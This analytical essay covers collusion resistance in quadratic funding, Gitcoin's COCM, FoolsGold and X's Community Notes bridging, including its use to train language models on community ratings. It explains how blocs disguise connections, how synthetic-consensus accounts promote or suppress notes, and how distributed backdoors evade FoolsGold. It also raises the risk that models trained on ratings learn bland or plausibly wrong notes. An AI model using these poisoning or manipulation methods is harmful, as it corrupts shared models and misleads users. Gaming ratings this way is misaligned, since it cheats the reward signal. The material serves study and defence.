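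At Gitcoin this overspending takes money from other projects, because each round has a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, which the platform divides in proportion to the subsidies the formula produces. Miller and colleagues imagine one project that benefits two people and another that benefits one person with many generous friends. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share of the pool approaches 100%.

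### A ceiling for each pair

In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposes a discount that needs no information about donors except what they gave. The sponsor multiplies the subsidy for each pair by

D / (D + M),

where D is a dollar amount that the sponsor chooses and M is the pair's total joint giving. To find M, the sponsor calculates √(a × b) for every project that both people supported and adds up the results. Before the discount, an ordered pair would draw M across all projects. It now draws D × M / (D + M), which is always less than D, however much the two people give. A bloc of n accounts contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so it can draw almost n(n − 1)D.

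The table gives the subsidy for a single project when D is $10.

| Donors | Ordinary subsidy | Subsidy with pairwise discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people giving $1 each | $2 | $1.82 |
| 2 people giving $1,000 each | $2,000 | $19.80 |
| 100 people giving $1 each | $9,900 | $9,000 |
| 100 people giving $1,000 each | $9,900,000 | $98,020 |

The discount stops two rich conspirators from draining the pool, which was Buterin's main worry. It does little to stop a hundred small colluding accounts, which lose only 9% of their subsidy. Setting D at one cent would cut their $9,900 subsidy to about $98, but it would also limit any two strangers to two cents of subsidy between them.

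Buterin suggests giving a lower D to accounts that have passed weaker identity checks. That would help against fake accounts but not against a hundred real employees of one company.

Colluders can also avoid the discount by never giving to the same project. In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one reader describes two conspirators who each persuade innocent people to support a different fake project. The donors have no previous connection, so both projects receive large subsidies. Buterin agrees that this could happen and doubts that any funding method can tell a useful project from one that has fooled its supporters.

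Another reader objects that people who care strongly about climate change, and support every climate project, would lose influence without colluding. Buterin concedes that his method treats strong shared preferences worse than ordinary quadratic funding does, but he thinks close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have other ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or taxes. That argument is reasonable for money but harder to apply to a shared model, because a close-knit group can't raise its own funds to change what everyone's chatbot says.

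### One square root per cluster

Cluster matching adds together the donations of similar donors before taking the square root. Gitcoin introduced it in 2023, during its eighteenth funding round, and explained it with the example of a company that tells its employees to donate to a project that benefits the company.

If four employees give $1 each, ordinary quadratic funding pays the project $16. Cluster matching treats the employees as one cluster and adds up their gifts before taking the square root, so the project gets only the $4 they gave. It would get (√2 + √2)², or $8, if the four donors came from two clusters of two, and $16 if each came from a different cluster.

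Gitcoin inferred the clusters from people's donations, treating donors who supported the same set of projects as one group. Miller and colleagues report that the platform dropped a scheme of this kind because of a security flaw. Members of a bloc could each give most of their money to the project they wanted to promote and a little to a different combination of other projects, which would put each member in a separate cluster. In a round with 20 projects, more than 500,000 combinations include the promoted project.

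Clusters can inflate a project's funding even when the information about them is accurate. Suppose Ann belongs to two clusters and the sponsor divides her $100 gift between them. The formula then matches the two halves as if they came from different donors, and the project gets (√50 + √50)², or $200, from her $100 gift.

### Connection-Oriented Cluster Match

In a 2022 paper, Miller and colleagues found that neither Buterin's discount nor cluster matching met their definition of collusion resistance, which has three parts:

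1. If one person gives x, the subsidy grows no faster than √x.
2. If a group gives x collectively, the subsidy also grows no faster than √x.
3. If x people join a group and each gives y, the subsidy grows no faster than √x as more people join, and no faster than √y as they give more.

Buterin's discount fails the third part because the number of pairs grows with the square of the bloc's size. Miller and colleagues designed Connection-Oriented Cluster Match (COCM) to meet all three, on the assumption that the sponsor knows exactly who belongs to which group. In its original form, a project receives

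sum of all gifts + sum over ordered pairs of different groups g and h of √(S(g, h) × S(h, g)).

S(g, h) is the total that members of g gave, with two adjustments. The formula first takes the square root of a member's gift if she belongs to h or shares any group with a member of h. It then divides each member's amount by the number of groups she belongs to, so that joining more groups doesn't multiply her influence.

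Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each give $100 to a project.

| Connections | Funding | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $600 |
| Ann and Ben share a group | $583 | $283 |
| Ann and Ben share one group, Ben and Cat another | $330 | $30 |
| All three share one group | $300 | $0 |

In the second row, if Ann and Ben both raise their gifts to $400, the subsidy doubles to $566. Under ordinary quadratic funding, it would rise from $600 to $1,600. The rule also cuts the subsidy to large blocs much more than Buterin's does. If 100 accounts in one group give $1 each and a single outsider gives $1, the subsidy is $20, compared with $10,100 under ordinary quadratic funding.

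The third row shows a weakness. Because Ben belongs to Cat's group, everybody is linked and the subsidy almost disappears, even though Ann and Cat may never have met. The size of the cut is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the unit of currency. If the sponsor calculated in cents, the $30 subsidy would be $3.

This sensitivity to overlapping groups made the formula unusable at Gitcoin. In the 2025 paper, Miller and colleagues explain that donors' groups overlapped so much that the formula often took the extra square root of every gift. Projects therefore received very similar amounts, and Gitcoin's staff, its funding-round managers and the projects themselves worried that good projects were not standing out.

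The second version drops the extra square root. For each pair of groups, it counts only donors who belong to exactly one of the two:

subsidy = sum over ordered pairs of groups g and h of √(A(g, h) × A(h, g)).

A(g, h) is the total given by people who are in g but not in h, with each gift multiplied by the strength of the donor's membership in g. Each person's membership strengths add up to 1.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this change removed the mathematical guarantees. To see how much it removed, suppose Ann and Ben are the project's only donors. They work together, each also belongs to a separate club, and each membership has a strength of one half.

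| Gift from each | Ordinary subsidy | First version of COCM | Second version of COCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $38 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $383 | $10,000 |

The second version halves the subsidy Ann and Ben can draw, but that subsidy still grows dollar for dollar with their gifts. Gitcoin went on to use this version, which has no proof of collusion resistance, after the version with a proof failed in practice.

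### Gitcoin's choice of groups

To run COCM, Gitcoin needed to know how its donors were connected. It first looked at public blockchain records of donors' memberships and the events they had attended, but only about 20% of donors had such records. So it decided to treat each project's donors as a group. Someone who gives 30% of her donations to a project belongs to that project's group with a strength of 0.3.

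Because of this choice, a gift from someone who supports only one project attracts no subsidy under the published formula. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to its group, so the formula can detect agreement across groups only through the other projects that donors support. If a donor gives to nothing else, the other side of every comparison that includes her is empty.

The earlier trick also works on this formula on a small scale. Suppose Ann and Ben each give $95 to the same project and 25 cents to each of 20 others, with no overlap between their lists. Their main project receives a subsidy of $190, the same as under ordinary quadratic funding, because the $5 each of them spreads across other projects makes them look unconnected. A large bloc would gain less, because its members would run out of separate projects and their gifts would fall under the same square roots.

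Gitcoin later changed how it measures connections between donors. Its *Leveling the Field* describes similarity scores that reflect indirect links as well as direct ones, which may make such disguises harder.

### How the money moved

*GG19 Program Round Results*, on Gitcoin's nineteenth round in late 2023, reports that switching to COCM moved $175,000 of a $600,000 matching pool from some projects to others. The most suspicious projects lost up to 85% of their match. Many of them published advice on how to earn airdrops, the free tokens that blockchain projects give to users, so people had reason to donate in the hope of a reward. These projects still received thousands of dollars, and a member of Gitcoin's team concluded that it would be better to exclude them before the round began.

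Before this round, Gitcoin had removed suspicious accounts using secret methods. It found that these methods would have improved the results by only 5% to 20% once the new formula was in place, and stopped using them. The change is useful because outsiders can check a published formula. But Gitcoin doesn't explain how it measured the improvement, and it continued to check identities separately.

A smaller round in 2024 shows the effect on individual projects. According to Gitcoin's *[GG22 Retrospective]*, 333 people donated to 17 projects that shared a $25,000 pool. These are some of the largest changes.

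| Project | Ordinary quadratic funding | COCM |
|---|---|---|
| Giveth | $4,110 | $2,078 |
| VoiceDeck | $5,000 | $3,138 |
| Allo Hacker Abode | $1,723 | $612 |
| Open Source Observer | $872 | $2,447 |
| 1Hive Gardens | $946 | $2,061 |
| Karma GAP | $993 | $2,060 |

Gitcoin attributes the cuts to Giveth and VoiceDeck to donors who had supported only one project. Some of those donors may have been fake or paid, but others may have been newcomers who had heard about one project they liked. We can't tell these groups apart from the amounts. In the discussion of the results, a defender of COCM said ordinary quadratic funding might suit rounds that expect many new donors.

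### Complaints from projects

Several projects did worse than they expected in GG20, the spring 2024 round, and Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results* includes their complaints. WalletX attracted 689 donors and about $1,340, the most in its category, but came second in matching funds. Its team had asked popular online figures to promote it to their followers. Miller replied that COCM gives less influence to people who donate to a single project, so recruiting newcomers may not have helped much.

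Another project, BerryLab, ranked 20th in its category by donations but 46th by matching funds. A participant on Gitcoin's forum compared it with a project that had fewer donors. That project's top 50 donors had together supported 152 of the 153 projects in the category, while BerryLab's top 50 had supported 34. Across the round, projects whose donors had more varied donation records tended to gain more from the switch to COCM.

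That correlation confirms that the formula worked as its designers intended, but it is poor evidence that the money went to better projects, because the measure of diversity came from the same donation records that the formula used. In those records, a community that joined to support one worthwhile project would look like a bloc.

ICDevs, a project whose supporters mostly came from outside the Ethereum community, suspected that 46 nearly identical donations had lowered its match. The same accounts had apparently donated to about 100 projects. If such donations could make a project's supporters look connected, an attacker could use them to hurt a rival. Miller recalculated the results without the donations and found almost no difference. He then added up to 5,000 similar fake accounts, which reduced the project's share of the pool by only about two millionths. This is reassuring about one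 kind of sabotage, though an attacker who copied a rival's donors more carefully might do better.

### What interviews and simulations add

In their 2025 paper, Miller and colleagues report on 38 rounds held since COCM was introduced, which together distributed about $4.5 million. Thirty-two of the rounds (84%) used COCM or a mixture of COCM and ordinary quadratic funding, and they accounted for about $4 million. The paper gives an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money rather than the share of rounds. Round managers could have chosen the old formula, so this is good evidence that they preferred the new one.

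The researchers also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six said ordinary quadratic funding tended to reward popularity, and several used the phrase "popularity contest". All eight thought COCM distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit their community. But one complained that COCM penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion after seeing projects deliver good work round after round.

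Half of the interviewees also worried that COCM gave people less reason to take part. Under the old formula, a $1 donation might attract $100 in matching funds, which excited donors and encouraged projects to recruit them. A developer who discounted connected contributors could face the same problem. Patients' groups and professional bodies might stop encouraging members to give feedback if each new member added very little influence.

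The interviews cover a narrow sample. Miller and colleagues left out Gitcoin's employees, donors and funded projects to avoid bias, but this also left out the people who lost money. One of the paper's authors worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the second version. Nobody randomly assigned rounds to one formula or the other, or measured which projects later proved useful.

Simulations tested whether COCM increases welfare when donors care about one another. Each had 25 donors in five groups, a single project and no limit on the sponsor's money. COCM came at least as close to the best possible welfare as ordinary quadratic funding, even when the groups gave little information about whom the donors cared about. But the simulated donors all acted sincerely, without opening fake accounts, selling their support or hiding their connections, and projects did not compete for a fixed pool.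 The simulations therefore support the claim that COCM corrects for friendship, but do not show how well it withstands a planned attack.

### From donations to preference labels

Miller presents COCM as a model for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment, and argues that counting people as if they were independent gives too much influence to those who are already organised, whatever the decision. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin had earlier made a related proposal in *Decentralized Society* (2022), suggesting that people hold non-transferable digital records of their memberships and credentials. AI developers could use these records to see which communities their data came from and look for contributors who would offset its biases.

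To apply the idea to a shared model, a developer would need a record of how contributors are connected and a rule that turns those connections into weights. Miller and colleagues supply part of the rule by extending COCM to quadratic voting, replacing an option's vote total with the square root of what the funding formula would pay it. In the original version of COCM, if everyone casts one vote and belongs to one group, an option's support is the sum, over all groups, of the square root of the number of members who chose it. Twenty members of one group who choose the same option therefore add as much support as about 4.5 people who share no group.

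When fitting a reward model, the developer could get the same total by giving each of the 20 a weight of about 0.22. But a fixed weight would discount them even when they disagreed. If ten chose each answer, the voting rule would give each side √10, or about 3.2, while the fixed weights would give each side only 2.2. To discount connected people only when they agree, the developer has to know how they judged the same question. That is difficult if each labeller sees different pairs of answers, unless the developer groups the pairs by topic and treats judgements on one topic as comparable.

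The developer could infer connections from the labels. One reader of Buterin's proposal suggested reducing the weight of any two people whose votes had matched in past polls. This avoids asking contributors about their lives, but people's labels will often match because one answer is plainly better. If 900 of 1,000 contributors correctly mark a false answer as worse, their agreement is a reason to trust the label. The developer would have to discount only agreement that the quality of the answers doesn't explain, which requires another way to judge quality.

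Connections are also easier to disguise with labels than with donations. Ann and Ben had to give some money to other projects to look unconnected. A chatbot user can rate 20 unrelated answers in a few minutes, so members of a bloc could build varied histories and still agree on the one topic they care about. The published version of COCM, if applied to topics instead of projects, would also give no weight to a doctor who rates only medical answers.

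### Discounting similar model updates

A similar idea appeared earlier in federated learning. FoolsGold, a 2018 defence, gives less weight to participants whose model updates are too similar to one another. Its designers assumed that Sybil accounts training towards the same goal would push the model in nearly the same direction, while updates from honest participants with different data would vary more.

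The server adds up each participant's updates over all the rounds so far and compares every two totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified version, a participant's weight is 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. Two accounts that send identical updates each get a weight of 0, and someone whose highest similarity is 0.2 gets 0.8. The full method rescales the weights and makes an allowance for honest participants who happen to resemble an attacker.

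FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, while Krum favours them. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold can work even if most of the accounts are fake, as long as the fake accounts behave alike. But it misses a lone attacker, whose updates resemble nobody else's, so a server needs another defence against such attackers.

In a later distributed backdoor attack, from 2020, each attacker trains on a different piece of the trigger, so their updates differ enough to get past FoolsGold. The combined model still responds when the whole trigger appears. FoolsGold may also give honest contributors less weight if their updates are similar, as those from five hospitals with similar patients might be.

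Unlike the evidence from Gitcoin, these experiments used trained models, but they concern hostile updates to the model's weights. A model update contains far more detail than a preference label. When two labellers both choose answer A, the developer has no angle between their contributions to measure.

### Who draws the groups

A correlation discount gives considerable power to whoever decides which connections count. In the earlier vote, 20 nurses joined 485 other people to beat 495 by ten votes. The table applies the square-root rule to the nurses and treats everyone else as unconnected.

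| How the developer groups the nurses | Support from the nurses | Total for their answer | Result against 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 20 strangers | 20 | 505 | Wins |
| By hospital, in ten pairs | 14.1 | 499.1 | Wins |
| By city, in two groups of ten | 6.3 | 491.3 | Loses |
| By profession, in one group | 4.5 | 489.5 | Loses |

All four groupings accurately describe the same people, and nobody's opinion changes between the rows. The developer could also search for connections among the other 980 contributors, which would change the totals again. By choosing the categories after seeing the votes, a developer could get the answer it prefers, so it would at least have to fix the categories beforehand and publish them.

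Broad categories produce especially odd results. Under the square-root rule, 10,000 members of one group who agree have the same influence as 100 strangers. That may suit accounts that one company controls, but it would be absurd for people who happen to live in the same country. *Decentralized Society* concedes that nobody had yet worked out the best formula for discounting correlated people, which would depend on the situation.

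Asking contributors to name their own groups would take some of this power away from the developer, but members of a bloc would have a reason to stay silent, because admitting membership would reduce their influence. Miller and colleagues leave how to encourage truthful answers to future research.

The discount would therefore fall most heavily on people whose ties are easy to see. A patients' association has a membership list, and a trade union's members may share an employer, but ten executives who agree on their ratings over dinner leave no such record. Better records would catch more of the executives, but the developer would also learn from them who belongs to which religious, political or medical community. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin acknowledge that membership records could automate redlining, the practice of denying services to people because of where they live. They argue that discrimination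 would at least be easier to see and contest than in today's opaque systems. For that, the people affected would need to see the records and the formula, which a company training a commercial chatbot has little reason to publish.

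## Requiring agreement between groups that usually disagree

A developer can count support only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree with each other, instead of discounting agreement among connected people. This is called bridging. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different views find it helpful.

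The pilot first used a supermajority rule, under which a note needed 84% helpful ratings. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain in *The Making of Community Notes* that counting votes would have been too easy to manipulate when X publishes the ratings and the code that scores them. They tried several alternatives, including versions of the method Google uses to rank web pages, and bridging did best in their tests. Meta now uses the same core formula, and TikTok and Google have built similar systems.

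### The rating formula

Community Notes records a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Each term accounts for a different reason why someone might like a note:

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u) is the leniency of this particular rater.
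- f(u) × f(n) is the match between the rater's outlook and the note's slant. It is positive when both have the same sign and negative when they differ.
- i(n) is the support that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

X shows a note if its score is above 0.40. The system fits all these numbers together, making its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings while penalizing large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for i(n) and 0.03 for f(n). Explaining support by a shared outlook therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality.

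The system infers each rater's outlook from their past ratings, without using political labels, and stores it as a single number. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice this number tracks politics closely, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

### Why a large one-sided bloc gains little

Selvam and colleagues describe scoring a note as fitting a line to a plot of its raters. Each rater's horizontal position is their outlook, and their vertical position is the rating they gave minus μ and their leniency. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's slant, and the line's height at zero is the note's score. The score is therefore an estimate of how much a rater in the middle would like the note.

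The table applies this to a note whose raters all have an outlook of either −0.5 (left) or 0.5 (right). It sets both μ and each rater's leniency to 0.17, their averages on X, and scales the penalties to the average number of ratings per note, which is about 69.

| Ratings from the left | Ratings from the right | Share helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 helpful | 50 not helpful | 50% | 0.15 |
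| 950 helpful | 50 not helpful | 95% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 helpful | None | 100% | 0.29 |
| 50 helpful | 50 helpful | 100% | 0.60 |

The bloc on the left is 19 times as large in the second row as in the first, but the score barely changes. The line already passed close to the left's ratings, so adding 900 more at the same point hardly moves it. In the third row, nobody on the right has rated the note, so many lines would fit. The penalties then favour a line that attributes most of the support to a shared outlook. Adding more raters on the left can't raise the score above about 0.29.

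A bloc closer to the middle has more effect. If the 1,000 raters in the third row had an outlook of −0.2, the score would be about 0.55. X would still not show the note, because it also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

### Training a language model on the ratings

Community Notes was designed to choose between notes that people had written. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes letting language models write notes too, while only humans rate them. The ratings would then be used to train the models, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

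In RLCF, the developer trains a reward model to predict how several types of user would rate a note. The bridging formula combines these predicted ratings into an expected score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring notes more likely. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's judgements, so a large bloc can change what it rewards. Under RLCF, extra ratings from one side would mainly affect the predicted ratings for that side, and one side's approval is not enough to earn a high score.

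An earlier system called Supernotes used similar predictions without training the model that wrote the notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes how a language model reads the existing notes on a post and drafts several new ones, which a simulated jury of diverse raters then judges. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for a different method that learns from how often researchers cite a paper. That method doesn't require agreement across groups, so a circle of researchers who cited one another could influence it.

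The closest thing to a real trial of RLCF is the Community Writer, X's own note-writing software. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026; this Miller is not the designer of COCM) reports that the software wrote 41% of the notes proposed in four weeks of June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get a poor early response.

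The Community Writer takes drafts from Grok 4.20, which is given detailed instructions, and from CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Several filters, one also trained on that data, then reject weak drafts. Miller, Baxter and four colleagues, all of whom work on the product, say that the training used information about what people had found helpful, but they don't say whether the bridging score served as the reward. Their results are for the whole system, so it is hard to know how much the training contributed.

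A language model can do well without such training. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer that relied on instructions and web searches. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Ideally, a bridging system would produce a much more even improvement across the groups.

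X showed 13% of those AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18.

None of these trials tested what would happen if a bloc manipulated the ratings used for training. A false note on X misleads the people who see that post, but a model trained on many such notes might repeat their slant in notes the bloc never rated. Independent tests may be difficult because X forbids developers from using its content to train or fine-tune foundation models.

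### Accounts that only appear to disagree

A bridging system infers who disagrees with whom entirely from past ratings, so a group can give its accounts rating histories that look like those of people with opposing views. If the accounts later support the same note, the formula treats their agreement as a sign of quality. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

The researchers tested the idea on X's public records up to January 2025, which contained 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. In a simulation, 100 accounts controlled by one group reached positions from about −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would push each note less than two weeks old over the threshold. They excluded older notes because X locks a note's status after two weeks.

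The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could push above 0.40. The middle column limits the accounts to the positions they reached in the simulation, while the last column allows the full range found among real raters.

| Original score | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
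| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline result, that a group could promote up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median, comes from the wider range of positions. The figure is 7.0% for positions that the simulated accounts actually reached. In either case, the group could not promote notes that raters clearly disliked, so the risk is mostly that it would promote mediocre notes that already had some support.

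Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which they say shouldn't happen in a rating system. Suppose the existing raters are all on the moderate left and like the note, and then someone on the far left dislikes it. The best-fitting line then rises towards the middle, so the formula predicts that people in the middle will like the note even more.

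They estimate that promoting one note costs $30.50, which covers ten accounts, each with a $3 monthly phone plan, and ten ratings at 5 cents of labour each. The estimate excludes the work of building the accounts' histories. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same rate. Even $80 is very little for a company or a political campaign, and the group could reuse the accounts.

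Proof of personhood would make extra accounts more expensive, but some groups of real people wouldn't have to fake their differences. A company's employees, for example, may sincerely disagree about politics but share an interest in promoting its products. Because the formula measures outlook on a single scale, their agreement would look like support from across the spectrum.

Adding more scales might reveal such groups, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system could then bridge differences that don't matter, such as whether people like jokes. The developer of a shared model would have to decide which disagreements matter for each kind of question. For example, agreement between political opponents may be a good test of an answer about immigration but is a poor test of an answer about accounting software.

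These results come from simulations of the core formula alone, not from manipulating notes on the live site. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. These roles gave them a chance to fix the problem, and X changed its system before they published. The roles also give them an interest in how secure the product appears.

### The defences on X

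X uses other checks alongside the core formula. It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in unusually similar ways, and can discard their ratings or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change most. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks make it riskier to use the same accounts repeatedly, but a group that promotes one note and then stops leaves much less evidence. The checks can also flag honest people who happen to agree.

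The study's defence uses sampling. Suppose X let only a random 1% of accounts rate each note. A group with ten accounts would then have, on average, a tenth of an account in the sample. To get ten accounts into the sample, the group would need about 1,000, which would raise the cost of its phone plans from $30 to $3,000.

Random sampling makes the attack harder still, because a group with 1,000 accounts would have only about a 54% chance of getting at least ten into the sample. To have a 95% chance, it would need around 1,570 accounts, which would cost about $4,700 a month.

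The version X adopted is less strict. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also invites some contributors to rate notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. It calculates a second score from these solicited ratings and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ by too much. This keeps the speed of open participation while making it harder for a bloc to choose its target. The hundredfold increase is an illustration of 1% sampling, not a measurement of this check.

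A developer could do something similar with chatbot feedback by comparing ordinary thumbs-up votes with ratings from randomly invited users. A large gap on one topic would be a reason to investigate before training on the votes. But a gap can also appear because the people who chose to vote know more about the topic than the invited users do.

### Blocking helpful notes

A check that stops suspicious notes from appearing doesn't help when a bloc wants to keep a good note hidden. Truong and colleagues studied this problem by running the Community Notes code on artificial data, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because they had created the notes, they knew which ones deserved to appear. Some simulated raters were "bad", meaning they deliberately marked down notes they recognised as helpful.

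Bad raters who marked down every helpful note needed to make up only about 12% of the pool to keep all of those notes from appearing. They didn't have to communicate, because they all followed the same simple rule. Community Notes filters out people whose ratings match the final result less than two-thirds of the time. The filter caught most bad raters while they were few, but at around 12% they began to change the results, so their ratings no longer looked wrong.

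In another set of simulations, coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the notes they targeted appeared, while other notes were unaffected. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side.

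These percentages imply very large blocs on X itself. The public data that Truong and colleagues used as their model contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. A group would need to be that large to suppress a whole category of notes, but to hide a single note it only has to outweigh the people who rate it.

The study also predates the check based on solicited ratings, and its simulated raters behaved as the formula assumes. Real raters fit those assumptions less well, which could make a bloc easier or harder to spot.

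Even with no bad raters, the system hid more than 40% of the helpful notes in most of the simulations. It hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes in a small test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, which suggests that many of the errors come from a shortage of ratings. On the real site, 88% of notes never get a final verdict.

### Whether each side has a veto

Critics of bridging object that either side can block whatever it dislikes. The line-fitting example shows that a few raters can be enough. Suppose 950 people on the left and 50 on the right all find a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.63. If 25 of the people on the right change their ratings to unhelpful, the score falls just below 0.40 and X hides the note, even though 97.5% of raters found it helpful.

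This power to block and the protection against large blocs both arise because the formula gives each side's average opinion roughly equal weight, however many people are on that side. A bloc of 950 therefore can't force a note through, but 25 people on the smaller side can stop one. If collusion resistance means keeping a group's influence close to its share of the population, bridging resists collusion to promote notes but can fail badly against collusion to block them.

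Baxter and colleagues reply that a correct note is of little use if half its readers won't believe it, and that showing it could make people trust the whole system less. They also say that opponents often agree on specific facts, for example that a video of a bombing is two years old. When the first note fails, someone may be able to write a better one.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, offers some evidence for the last point. It found that X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics but only 5.7% of human-written ones. Raters were also less likely to complain that the AI notes were biased or speculative. The comparison isn't exact, because AI and human writers chose different posts, but it suggests that many political notes fail because of how their writers word them.

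The same study also suggests that one-sided support remains a major obstacle. Of the 31,464 AI notes, about 22,500 were still waiting for a verdict. R Street Institute classed 7,040 of these as short of ratings and attributed the rest to a filter that holds back notes with support from only one side. The notes held back by the filter would make up about half of all the AI notes. Raters on the other side may have vetoed some of them and may never have seen others.

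When raters can't agree on a note, X doesn't show it, but a chatbot still has to respond to the user. If no answer wins support from both sides, the developer has to choose a default, and whichever side prefers that default has a reason to block everything else. This applies even if the default is a refusal to answer, because one side may prefer a refusal.

Bridging also protects only the groups that its formula distinguishes. The low-income students who want a chatbot to mention the Pell Grant probably hold a wide range of political views, so a formula with a single political scale would not treat them as a side or give their shared need special protection. If the developer added a scale for income, the students could block answers they disliked, but the wealthier majority could also keep blocking the answer that mentions the grant.

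### Whether bridging favours bland answers

A model can also learn to satisfy both sides by writing notes with very little content. Li and colleagues expect that a simple version of RLCF would quickly settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new approach or a different line of research, so that the model keeps searching for better ways to persuade people who disagree. Nobody has shown that this works, and a model might learn to vary its wording without making its notes more useful.

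Li and colleagues also worry that a model could learn to write notes that seem balanced and well sourced but are wrong. Bridging gives some protection, because people who disagree are likely to notice different mistakes. A 2024 study that Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite found that 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study came before X allowed AI to write notes, and models trained to get high ratings might make errors that both sides overlook. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack each note and another defend it, with a human rater as the judge.

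Some evidence suggests that criticism can improve notes without making them overly cautious. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 notes that a language model drafted and then revised in response to volunteers' comments. The notes became more helpful, and the biggest improvements came from comments that challenged the draft's main claim. X still showed these notes less often than those written by humans or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.
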